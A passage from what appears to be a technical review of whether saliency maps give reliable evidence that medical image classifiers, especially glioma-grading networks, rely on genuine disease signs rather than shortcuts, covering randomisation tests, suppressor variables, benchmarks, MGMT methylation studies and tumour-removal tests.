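XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method significantly better than the average mask, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Its maps looked the most accurate but were among the least sensitive to what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation passed the test, yet on pneumonia it located the disease about as well with an untrained network as with a trained one (*p* = 0.6). SmoothGrad located it better with the untrained network.

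An average mask would probably do worse for gliomas, which occur in many parts of the brain. But an untrained network is an equally simple comparison, and it would show how much of the overlap with the tumour mask comes from the image alone.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the randomisation test on other data. *Signal or noise?* covers networks that detect an irregular heart rhythm from electrocardiograms. The correlation between original and randomised maps fell to nearly zero for most methods. It fell more slowly for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and never quite reached zero.

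In *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect tumours on two-dimensional MRI images and tested its Grad-CAM maps on 200 of them. For the tumour images, the mean rank correlation between original and randomised maps was within 0.04 of zero, and the researchers concluded that the maps depended on the learned weights.

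That is true on average, but the standard deviation was 0.44. If the correlations were roughly normally distributed, more than a tenth of the tumour images would have had a correlation above 0.5. Some of this spread is probably chance, because a Grad-CAM map has few independent cells. Still, even with a mean near zero, an individual patient's map may have changed little.

### Healthy tissue that helps the network

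A map can also depend fully on the learned weights and still mislead. Suppose a network uses two measurements of brightness. The first, *x*₁, comes from the tumour and combines a disease signal *s* with the general brightness *d* of the scan, which varies between patients for technical reasons. The second, *x*₂, comes from healthy tissue and contains only *d*:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The best score subtracts one from the other:

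$$y=x_1-x_2=(s+d)-d=s$$

In this invented example, *s* is 2 in HGG and 0 in LGG:

| Patient | *s* | *d* | Tumour, *x*₁ | Healthy tissue, *x*₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGG, darker scan | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| HGG, brighter scan | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| LGG, darker scan | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| LGG, brighter scan | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The brightness of healthy tissue, *x*₂, takes the same two values in both grades, so it can't indicate the grade on its own. The tumour's brightness isn't enough either, because a value of 5 occurs in both grades. But the difference between the two brightnesses separates the grades perfectly. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable because it lets the model suppress unwanted variation.

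The HGG score has a slope of 1 for the tumour and −1 for the healthy tissue, so a gradient map of absolute values would show both equally brightly. If the program sets negative values to zero instead, the HGG map shows only the tumour. But if the LGG score is the negative of the HGG score, the LGG map then shows only the healthy tissue. This could be one reason maps for LGG outputs often look less convincing, although no glioma study described here has tested it.

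The map correctly shows that the network uses the healthy tissue, and the network would grade worse without it. The map misleads only readers who assume that every bright region is a sign of disease. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, call such highlighting a false positive because they want maps to show features that are statistically related to the label. The same highlighting is useful to a developer looking for faults.

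In real scans, a network could use healthy white matter as a reference for judging how bright a tumour is on FLAIR. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a network uses background pixels to correct for the lighting of a photograph. Standardising each scan removes much of the variation in overall brightness, so the effect may be smaller in glioma networks than in the table. But brightness can still be uneven within a scan.

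A suppressor can also lie inside the tumour. A network that measures enhancement has to subtract T1 from T1c, so T1 would receive weight even if T1 alone carried no information about grade. A radiologist who expected only T1c to matter might wrongly distrust the map.

### Artificial lesions on healthy brains

With real scans, nobody knows exactly which voxels contain information about the label. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) therefore built a dataset in which they did know. They took two-dimensional T1 slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five bright artificial lesions to each slice, either all regular or all irregular in shape. The network had to decide which type each slice contained.

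The group defined shape by compactness, which compares a lesion's area *A* with that of a circle of the same perimeter *P*:

$$c=\frac{4\pi A}{P^2}$$

Regular lesions had a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4, where a circle has a compactness of 1. The lesions blend with the brain tissue beneath them, so the surrounding tissue may help a network estimate and remove that background, which would make the surrounding tissue a suppressor.

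The researchers started from two versions of VGG-16, a widely used network for photographs. One had been trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the other to classify a person's sex from healthy MRI slices. They then retrained each on the lesion task to five degrees, from only the first block of convolutional layers to the whole network. For each degree, they trained 15 networks and kept the most accurate.

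They compared seven methods: plain gradient, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and LRP. For a slice whose lesions cover *n* pixels, they measured the share of the map's *n* highest values that fell on lesions. As baselines, they used an untrained network and two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters.

A correct output from an accurate network did not guarantee a good saliency map. All the networks except those retrained least were more than 90% accurate, and the researchers evaluated maps only for the 2,371 test slices that every network had classified correctly. Map quality still differed greatly between methods, and maps from the same method ranged from very good to very poor. In an example slice with four lesions, most methods found most but generally not all of the lesions.

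Networks pre-trained on photographs were consistently more accurate, but their deconvolution maps, and to some extent their guided backpropagation maps, were considerably worse. When most layers kept their pre-trained weights, the maps were worse for every method. More retraining generally improved the maps, though for some methods the improvement levelled off or slightly reversed.

More accurate networks tended to have better maps, so Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy. Among these, the networks pre-trained on MRI consistently had better maps. A developer who chooses the most accurate network for a glioma study may therefore get less reliable maps if that network was pre-trained on ImageNet.

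The benchmark is a limited model of glioma grading because it uses one type of network, one sequence and lesions that differ only in shape, a distinction with no medical meaning. As in Jin and colleagues' test with synthetic tumours, the informative feature is an outline, so saliency values just outside a lesion may not be entirely wrong. Clark and colleagues also note that nobody has specified or measured the suppressors in these images. When a map highlights tissue outside the lesions, the cause could be a suppressor, noise or a weakness of the method.

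### Correcting for suppressors

For a linear model, a known correction removes suppressors from the explanation. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output, which measures how strongly the two vary together. In the example above, the output *y* equals *s*. If *s* and *d* are independent, the weights of 1 and −1 become

$$\text{tumour: }\operatorname{Cov}(s+d,\,s)=\operatorname{Var}(s),\qquad \text{healthy tissue: }\operatorname{Cov}(d,\,s)=0$$

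The tumour keeps its importance and the healthy tissue gets none.

Gjølbye and colleagues extended this to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one image, as LIME does. It then calculates how each region's brightness varies with that model's output across similar training images. A region that helps only by cancelling background should get a value near zero.

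They tested PatternLocal on a smaller version of the lesion dataset, using a network that was more than 90% accurate. The table shows the share of each map that fell on lesions, first for the whole map and then for only the values above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The distance columns show how far the map's values would have to move to match the lesions, so lower is better.

| Method | On lesions, whole map | Distance, whole map | On lesions, top values | Distance, top values |
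|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 3.1% | 0.166 | 17.3% | 0.102 |
| LIME | 2.9% | 0.171 | 2.4% | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.6% | 0.101 | 46.2% | 0.166 |
| DeepLIFT | 10.3% | 0.103 | 43.1% | 0.171 |
| Gradient SHAP | 10.2% | 0.102 | 44.6% | 0.158 |
| Plain gradient | 6.7% | 0.124 | 19.6% | 0.171 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.7% | 0.124 | 19.7% | 0.167 |
| Sobel filter | 5.0% | 0.137 | 0.0% | 0.276 |
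| Laplace filter | 4.4% | 0.131 | 0.0% | 0.185 |

Every method placed at least 89% of its whole map outside the lesions. Over the whole map, PatternLocal was hardly better than LIME and worse than both edge detectors. It had the lowest distance only when the researchers kept just the top values, and even then integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP placed far more of their maps on lesions. But the top values from those three methods were almost all on lesions in some images and almost all outside them in others.

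These results do not yet support using PatternLocal on gliomas. The researchers tuned its settings with the true lesion masks, but a developer would not have a mask showing which voxels of a real tumour are informative. The method also assumes that the same region is comparable across patients, but a region that contains tumour in one patient usually contains healthy tissue in another. In a related test with geometric shapes that moved around a background of correlated noise, PatternLocal did no better than the edge detectors.

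### On the tumour and off it

When a saliency map highlights the tumour, the main concern is that the map reflects only the image and nothing the network learned. To check, a developer can compute the same map with an untrained network and run an edge detector on the same scan. If both also highlight the tumour's enhancing rim, the trained network's map adds no evidence that the network uses enhancement. If only the trained network's map highlights the rim, training made a difference, but the rim may still not have decided the grade.

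When a map highlights areas outside the tumour, the same comparison can show whether the ventricles or the brain border are bright merely because they have sharp edges. If the highlighting depends on training, the region could be a suppressor or a shortcut. Training a separate classifier on that region alone can help distinguish them, because a shortcut predicts the label by itself, unlike a pure suppressor. In Asare's images, the background alone predicted the class well, so it was not a pure suppressor.

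A suppressor can still cause errors at a new hospital. If a different scanner brightened healthy tissue but not the tumour, the subtraction that worked in training would make every tumour look less malignant.

A map can also peak outside the expected region without any change in the network's decisions. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, took a simple linear model that recognised handwritten digits and gave it a large weight on the top-left pixel, the same for all ten digits. This moved the peak of its map off the digit in every image. The extra weight raised all ten scores equally, so every prediction stayed the same and accuracy remained at 79.51%.

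## Is agreement with radiological knowledge good evidence?

It is reasonable to check a glioma network against radiological knowledge, because a network can learn shortcuts that work only in the collection its training scans came from. Radiologists learned the signs of high-grade tumours from other patients in many hospitals, and biology explains some of those signs, such as enhancement. A network that uses the same signs is therefore less likely to depend on a shortcut and should do better on new patients.

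Al-Quraishi and colleagues use a version of this argument when they say that restricting a network to the segmented tumour leads it to features more closely associated with tumour biology. Jang and colleagues apply it to single patients. In their examples, the high saliency values lay on the enhancing rim in an IDH-wildtype glioblastoma and on non-enhancing tissue in an IDH-mutant astrocytoma, as the known biology of the two types would suggest.

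The argument can fail in two ways. First, a plausible map may not reflect how the network works. Wang and Wang point out that expert knowledge is independent of both the network and the dataset, so nothing guarantees that the network works the way an expert expects. Second, even a faithful map shows only which region the network uses, and the argument holds only if the network uses the right sign within that region. For example, a network that measures the size of the enhancing rim uses the same region as a radiologist, but for a different reason.

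### What a match rules out

A match between map and tumour is evidence for the right signal only if a network with the wrong signal would be less likely to produce it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *R* mean that the network grades by genuine signs of malignancy, *S* that it uses a shortcut, and *M* that its map falls on the tumour:

$$P(R\mid M)=\frac{P(M\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(M\mid R)\,P(R)+P(M\mid S)\,P(S)}$$

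The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer thinks a network is equally likely to use the right signal or a shortcut, so that *P*(*R*) = *P*(*S*) = 0.5, and that a network using the right signal would produce a map on the tumour with probability 0.9. If a shortcut would put the map there with probability 0.2, a match raises the probability of the right signal to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If a shortcut would put it there with probability 0.8, a match raises the probability of the right signal only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53, barely above the initial 0.5.

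| Rival explanation | Chance of a map on the tumour | Probability of the right signal after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain border or skull | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Scanner or hospital trace spread over the image | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tumour size, or an intensity scale visible in the tumour | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Any shortcut, if the saliency method mostly reflects the image | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

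A match with radiological knowledge is evidence against a shortcut at the brain border, like the one Pereira and colleagues suspected, because such a shortcut would usually shift the map away from the tumour. It is hardly any evidence against a shortcut based on tumour size. For scanner traces, the evidence is somewhere in between, because a scanner that produces sharper images affects every strong edge, and the tumour's rim is one of the strongest.

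A developer doesn't know which shortcut a network may have learned. Suppose the border and tumour size each have a probability of 0.25, leaving 0.5 for the right signal. A match then raises the probability of the right signal to 0.64 and lowers that of the border to 0.07, but it also raises that of size slightly, to 0.29. Maps from a hundred more patients would not rule out size, because nearly all of them would also highlight the tumour if the network relied on its size.

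In most rows, a mismatch changes the odds more than a match does. With the border as the rival, a match multiplies the odds of the right signal by 4.5, while a mismatch divides them by 8. This assumes that a good network has a 0.9 chance of producing a map on the tumour. The chance could be lower, because a good network might also use mass effect, which can appear far from the tumour. If it were 0.6, a mismatch would leave the probability of the right signal at 0.33 instead of 0.11.

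A developer whose HGG and LGG scans came mostly from different hospitals should also start with a lower probability. If size could explain the match almost as well (0.8), a starting probability of 0.2 rises only to 0.22.

### Chest X-ray networks trained to look in the right place

If relying on the right image regions makes a network work better on new data, then training it to rely on them should improve both its saliency maps and its accuracy. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started out assuming this was true and tested it on chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

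They gave networks masks of the relevant region during training and compared five ways of using them:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image.
- ActDiff shows the network the whole image but penalises any difference between its internal values for that image and for the shuffled copy.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from those internal values whether the image was shuffled, and rewards the classifier for preventing this.
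- GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") both penalise gradients outside the mask, with slightly different formulas.

With *o* for the network's internal values at one layer, the ActDiff training objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,\big\lVert o(x_{\text{shuffled}})-o(x)\big\rVert_2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when nothing outside the mask affects the internal values.

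In a first experiment with artificial images, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. A small box in one corner indicated the answer in the training images, but the researchers reversed its position in the test images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUC of 0. Across all the networks, those whose saliency maps overlapped more with the crosses tended to be more accurate, as the argument predicts. Networks trained with masking were an exception, because they classified new images well even though their maps still highlighted the box.

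The researchers then built two tasks from real X-rays. In one, networks detected an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. The mask was a plain circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the other task, networks detected pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Here the masks were boxes around the diseased area.

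To measure overlap, they kept as many of the map's highest pixels as the mask contained and computed the IoU. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with overlap measured on plain gradient maps:

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
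| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The ordinary pneumonia network did much worse than guessing because the link between beam direction and pneumonia was reversed in the test. If the healthy patients had the opposite mix of beam directions to the sick ones, a network that used only beam direction would have an AUC of about 0.10.

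ActDiff raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, but overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Overlap also fell on integrated gradients maps (0.05 to 0.02) and occlusion maps (0.08 to 0.04). GradMask had the best overlap on pneumonia but predicted it no better than guessing. For the enlarged heart, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but masked training had the highest AUC with slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps are useful for diagnosing whether a network has learned the wrong features.

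Accuracy more than tripled without any improvement in the saliency maps. The fall in overlap from 0.10 to 0.08 is less certain, because all the pneumonia overlaps were low and the change is about the size of the variation between training runs. The paper also describes this change inconsistently, calling it a minor increase in one sentence.

The same experiments also give some support to the check, because networks that learned a shortcut tended to have worse maps. When the researchers trained ordinary networks on versions of both tasks without the misleading cue, overlap was 0.48 for the enlarged heart and 0.17 for pneumonia, compared with 0.40 and 0.10 when the cue was present. The other two kinds of map differed in the same direction. But a developer has no shortcut-free network for comparison, and so could not tell whether an overlap of 0.40 was a warning.

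The results apply only partly to 3D glioma MRI. Beam direction changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so overlap should detect this kind of shortcut poorly. A circle or a box is also much cruder than a glioma mask. Viviano and colleagues add that their samples were small, that they made the training and test data differ greatly, and that misleading features can lie inside a mask. Most glioma networks are also trained without masks. A closer test would compare overlap with external accuracy across many glioma networks.

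Other experiments test whether explanations reveal a known shortcut. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites two. In one, also on enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, two of six saliency methods responded strongly to the planted cue. In the other, across five image tasks, explanations identified the misleading signal only some of the time.

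### MGMT methylation as a negative control

A negative control for this check would be a task where tumours are visible but the scans contain little or no information about the label. If saliency maps highlighted the tumour there too, a match could not be strong evidence that a network has found the right signal. Predicting MGMT promoter methylation is close to such a task.

MGMT is a gene for an enzyme that repairs DNA, including the damage that the chemotherapy drug temozolomide does to tumour cells. Methylation, a chemical change to the gene's promoter, can switch the gene off, which makes the drug work better. *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that among patients with IDH-wildtype glioblastoma at one Korean hospital, the median time to progression or death was 514 days with methylation and 328 days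 without it. Doctors need a tissue sample to test for methylation, so predicting it from MRI would be valuable.

Early studies reported accuracies of 83% to 95% for predicting MGMT promoter methylation from MRI. *Computer-aided diagnosis and prediction in brain disorders*, a 2022 review, cites a pooled AUC of 0.87 from three studies. Accuracy fell sharply on the scans released for the 2021 BraTS challenge, which covered 585 patients, 307 of them with methylation. *Is it Possible to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation from Brain Tumor MRI* (Saeed, Hardan and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of networks on these data. *MGMT promoter methylation status prediction using MRI scans?* (Saeed, Ridzuan and colleagues, 2023) is a larger follow-up, and *MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection* (Robinet, Siegfried and colleagues, 2023) added patients from Toulouse.

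| Evaluation | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2021 challenge | 585 for training | Best of 1,555 teams: AUC 0.62 |
| Saeed and colleagues, 2022 | 582 | AUC 0.53 to 0.64 in the main experiments |
| Saeed and colleagues, 2023 | Same collection | Mean AUC 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Kim and colleagues | 985, including the 585 | 80% of 420 networks did not differ significantly from chance in accuracy |
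| Robinet and colleagues | 574 from the same collection, plus 98 | AUC 0.60 to 0.65 in validation |

These five evaluations share most of their patients, so their results are not independent. But Kim and colleagues also tested the winning program from the challenge on 400 patients from their own hospital, where its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.56. Robinet and colleagues considered whether the labels were at fault. The dataset counts a tumour as methylated above a threshold of 10%, so tumours at 9% and 11% get opposite labels despite nearly equal methylation. Robinet and colleagues knew the exact percentage for their 98 additional patients, and the network did no better on the clear cases than on those near the threshold.

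The networks were able to learn, since the same type, a small 3D network called ResNet-10, reached an AUC of 0.856 when Saeed and colleagues trained it to tell benign from malignant lung nodules. The ResNet-10 trained on MGMT had a training loss that stayed near 0.7. A network that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69, so the MGMT network had learned almost nothing that separated the classes.

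Saeed and colleagues published Grad-CAM and occlusion maps for eight patients, half of whom the network had classified correctly. In many cases the maps located the tumour even though the prediction was wrong, but in at least one case they missed it. The researchers concluded that the network detected the abnormality but found nothing within it that indicated methylation.

This is a serious problem for the check, because some of the maps may have been faithful. A high occlusion value on the tumour means the output did respond to the tumour, but that response didn't help predict the label. The effect may also have been tiny, since most of the network's probabilities lay close to 0.5. A heatmap scaled to its own maximum looks equally vivid whether hiding the tumour changes the probability by 0.02 or by 0.5.

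Eight example maps are too few to show how often this happens, and nobody measured their overlap with the tumour masks. An AUC around 0.6 could also mean that the scans contain a weak signal. Still, the experiment suggests that the chance that a map highlights the tumour when there is no useful signal is closer to the invented 0.8 than to 0.2.

### High accuracy can have the same fault

An accurate network can owe its results to data leakage, in which information about the test patients gets into training. This problem remains even if developers apply the check only to networks that have already proved accurate, on the grounds that nobody would use one with an AUC of 0.6.

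Robinet and colleagues examined earlier radiomics work that reported accuracies of 89% and 93% on 53 patients. They could reproduce these figures only when they used all the patients to choose the most predictive measurements before splitting the patients for cross-validation. When they split the patients first, the results were close to random. They also suspected leakage in studies that treat each 2D slice as a separate case, because slices from one patient can end up in both training and test sets.

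*Decoding MGMT Methylation* (2025) reports 97.8% accuracy from ten-fold cross-validation on 13,716 images, and presents activation maps as insight into how the network classifies images. If the folds divided images instead of patients, the network could have recognised patients from the training set by their tumours, since every glioblastoma has its own shape. The maps would then correctly show that the network used the tumour, and accuracy would be high, but the network would fail on new patients.

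Newer work has not settled whether MRI can predict methylation. *Radiomics and AI-Based Prediction of MGMT Methylation Status in Glioblastoma* reports an accuracy of 81.6% for 146 patients, also from cross-validation, and recommends validation on independent data. *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma* describes studies as still split, with some finding little or no correlation and others reporting high performance. Alyahya, Alruwayqi and Alqarni (2025), in *Multi-View MRI Approach for Classification of MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma Patients*, compare a new method with earlier ones on the BraTS data and share a reproducible pipeline of published models, which should make such claims easier to check.

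### The case against plausibility

Jin and colleagues warn that plausibility is weak evidence, and they recommend against using it at all to evaluate or improve explanation methods. They compare an explanation method to a microscope, which should show what is there. A saliency map should likewise show the network's decision process, so a human expert's explanation is the wrong standard for judging it.

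Their second argument is that plausibility depends on both the network and the saliency method. If a developer keeps the network fixed and picks the method with the most plausible maps, the maps look better but the network's decisions don't change. That method may not give the most plausible maps for another network. The group compared twelve methods on glioma grading and on knee lesions, and a method's plausibility on one task was only moderately correlated with its plausibility on the other.

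More plausible maps can also do harm when the network is wrong. Jin and colleagues call a plausible map for a wrong output a misleading explanation. Among the sixteen methods they tested, those with higher average plausibility on glioma scans also produced more misleading explanations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because it follows almost directly from the definition. A method that places more of every map on the tumour will do so whether the predicted grade is right or wrong.

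The group's evidence about doctors comes from a new analysis of the study with 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons rated the maps 6.45 out of 10 on average when their final answer agreed with the network's and 3.82 when it did not. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for how easy each scan was. They read it as indirect support for the idea that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept a grade. However, the surgeons' decisions could also have affected their ratings, since a surgeon who has already decided that a tumour is low-grade may give a low rating to any map that supports a high grade.

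Their most general argument is mathematical. Suppose a doctor either accepts the network's grade or decides alone, and is more likely to accept when the map looks plausible. If plausibility has nothing to do with whether the network is right, the doctor accepts right and wrong grades at the same rate *a*, and the accuracy of the two together is

$$p_{\text{team}}=a\,p_{\text{network}}+(1-a)\,p_{\text{doctor}}$$

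This accuracy is a weighted average of the network's and the doctor's, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. If the network is right in 88% of patients and the doctor in 82.5%, an acceptance rate of 90% gives 87.5%. The hospital would do slightly better using the network alone.

The result changes if maps look worse when the network is wrong. Suppose the doctor accepts 90% of right grades but only 50% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 patients, the network grades 880 correctly and the doctor accepts 792 of those grades. The doctor then decides alone on 88 patients whom the network had graded correctly and 60 whom it had not, and is right about 122 of them. Together they are right in 914 patients, or 91.4%. (The real gain would be smaller, because the surgeons in the study were much less accurate on the scans that the network got wrong.)

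For a doctor, it matters most whether plausibility correlates with correctness. Jin and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 for the sixteen methods on glioma grading.

### In defence of the check

Much of this criticism concerns the choice between saliency methods, whereas a developer checking a glioma network usually has one method and wants to judge the network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports that some researchers argue that asking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model but does not test whether the explanation is faithful. Jin and colleagues themselves accept that training a network towards plausible maps, with the method fixed, may help it learn better features, although the X-ray experiments show that this can't be taken for granted.

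The check also takes little effort, and as a screen it can be useful even if it catches only some faults, such as the bright brain border in the 2018 maps. A mismatch can be more informative than a match, so a developer can reasonably treat a mismatch as grounds for suspicion without treating a match as proof. A mismatch still needs investigation. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that an unreasonable explanation can come from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method.

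Another defence of agreement is that doctors have to make sense of an explanation before they can use it, and a map that never resembles anything they recognise will not help them. In their 2022 evaluation, Jin and colleagues themselves treated plausibility as a clinical requirement, because it lets doctors judge whether a decision is sound, with faithfulness as a precondition. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a framework for evaluating explanations, still includes plausibility among its criteria, on the grounds that it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

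Easier acceptance is a good reason to want plausible maps from a sound network, but plausibility alone is a poor reason to trust a network. Critics worry that plausible maps will make networks easier to accept. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes a middle position, treating plausibility and faithfulness as both desirable but warning that a plausible, unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how the model works.

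The best defence of the check is that agreement becomes informative once a developer has shown that the maps are faithful. In the invented example, a faithful method might lower the probability that a border shortcut puts the map on the tumour from 0.2 to 0.05. A match would then raise the probability that the network uses the right signal from 0.5 to 0.95. But a faithful map of a network that measures tumour size would fall on the tumour about as often as a map of a good network, so a match would leave the probability near 0.5. Faithfulness therefore makes the check much better at excluding shortcuts outside the tumour, but no better at excluding those inside it. The occlusion maps for MGMT are a likely example of this limit.

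A more specific prediction would help detect shortcuts inside the tumour. Many bad networks produce saliency maps that fall on the tumour, but fewer produce maps that move from the rim to non-enhancing tissue when the tumour type changes, provided that the researchers correct for region size. Jang and colleagues looked for roughly this change.

### When the network and the radiologist disagree

A map may disagree with radiological knowledge because the network relies on a shortcut or a suppressor variable, or because the saliency method is poor. The network may also have found something true that radiologists don't yet use. Jin and colleagues don't count an implausible map as a misleading explanation when the network's output is correct, because such maps can help people detect bias or discover new knowledge.

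A shortcut and a discovery can look identical in a saliency map. For example, the bright ventricles in the 2018 maps could reflect mass effect or the patient's age. Developers who rejected every implausible network would discard any discoveries along with the shortcuts, but if they explained every odd map as a discovery, they could no longer use radiological knowledge as a check.

Radiological knowledge is also incomplete, for example on MGMT methylation. Kim and colleagues list earlier reports that link methylation to nodular enhancement and mass-like oedema, and its absence to thick enhancement and infiltrative oedema. They also cite several studies that found no difference in conventional MRI features between methylated and unmethylated tumours. Robinet and colleagues mention further reports that associate ring enhancement with unmethylated tumours. A developer who knew only the positive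 reports could have found that a saliency map highlighting the enhancing rim agreed with the literature, even though the network was hardly better than guessing.

Radiological knowledge about grade is better established but still has gaps. Most molecular glioblastomas do not enhance, so a network that graded them correctly would have to rely on other features, and its maps might look wrong to anyone expecting a bright rim. The check would then favour a network that misses these tumours over a more accurate one.

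Radiological knowledge is not fully independent of the labels, because surgeons aim biopsies at enhancing tissue. If the needle misses the high-grade part of a non-enhancing tumour, the tumour is wrongly labelled low-grade, which is also what a radiologist would expect from the lack of enhancement. A network trained on such labels will learn to agree with both the labels and the radiologist.

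## Which tests give stronger evidence?

A network that grades by tumour size can produce the same saliency maps as one that grades by enhancement. To tell them apart, a developer can write down what should happen if the network uses the right signs, then change the scan, the training data or the network. A result that contradicts the prediction is evidence that the network doesn't use those signs.

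### Removing the tumour

If a network grades by the tumour, it should be unable to separate HGG from LGG patients once the tumour is removed. To test this, the developer replaces the tumour in every test scan, runs the network again and recalculates the AUC. Changes in individual grades are harder to interpret, because the network has to output HGG or LGG even for a brain without a tumour. If it labelled every such brain LGG, all the HGG grades would change and none of the LGG grades would, but the AUC would still fall to about 0.5, as expected. If the AUC stays high, the network is using other information, which could be a shortcut or mass effect, since the ventricles remain displaced.

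The simplest method is to fill the tumour with zeros, as Jin and colleagues did in 2022, but this creates an unnatural image. The hole also keeps the tumour's size, shape and position, so a network could still grade the tumour by its size.

Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) included a control for this problem in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of networks that classify two-dimensional brain images by tumour type. They widened each tumour mask by 8 pixels and filled it with the median brightness of the rest of the head. They also trained a simple classifier on the mask alone, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. Its accuracy indicates how much a network could learn from the filled area alone.

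Generated healthy tissue avoids the hole altogether. *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) tested this on mammograms, and *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) repeated it:

| Study | AUC, original images | Healthy tissue replaced | Diseased tissue replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
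| *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Both papers conclude that the network responded to the diseased tissue, because replacing healthy tissue made almost no difference. But an AUC of 0.83 is far above chance (0.5), so the network may have relied largely on tissue outside the masses, or the replacement may have left traces of them.

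*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) has a much clearer result. A network estimated the brightness of the left pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain. Its estimates explained 74% of the variation between people, but none when the pallidum was masked out. The researchers had corrected the brightness measurement so that other brain regions could not predict it. This correction is impossible for a glioma's grade.

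Replacing a glioma with generated healthy tissue is still difficult. The BraTS dataset for this task has 1,251 scans but only the T1 sequence (*U-Net Based Healthy 3D Brain Tissue Inpainting*, 2025). A grading network needs matching tissue on all four sequences, since healthy tissue on T1 and a tumour on FLAIR would be another unnatural input. Speed is less of an obstacle, because *fastWDM3D* (2025) needs two generation steps where an earlier model needed 1,000. But *Post-Processing Methods for Improving Accuracy in MRI Inpainting* (Kulkarni, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) found that existing models had stopped improving when used on their own. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, often failed to remove large tumours completely from BraTS images. Since large tumours are more often high-grade, the remnants could keep the AUC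 high, which could be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut.

### Training without the tumour

A developer can also train a new network on scans with the tumour removed, to test whether the rest of the image predicts the grade. Asare trained background-only classifiers like this to predict tumour type.

Classifiers can score well on even cruder inputs. In the public collection that Duong and colleagues examined, a classifier given only the image's size, proportions and colour mode distinguished tumour from no-tumour images with 91.8% accuracy, against 75% for always answering "tumour". Another, given only an 8 × 8 pixel thumbnail, identified the class (one of three tumour types or no tumour) with 78.1% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. Removing the background and standardising size and brightness lowered this only to 69.7%. Some of that accuracy may come from the tumour itself, because a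 large tumour can be visible in a thumbnail.

BraTS scans all have the same dimensions, so image size would not help a classifier predict grade. A glioma test could instead use a few brightness statistics, the outline of the brain, and the brain with the tumour cut out. If a classifier succeeded with the tumour cut out, that would not prove that the data contain a shortcut, because mass effect and age also predict grade. The developer could check whether a classifier given only age and ventricular displacement does equally well.

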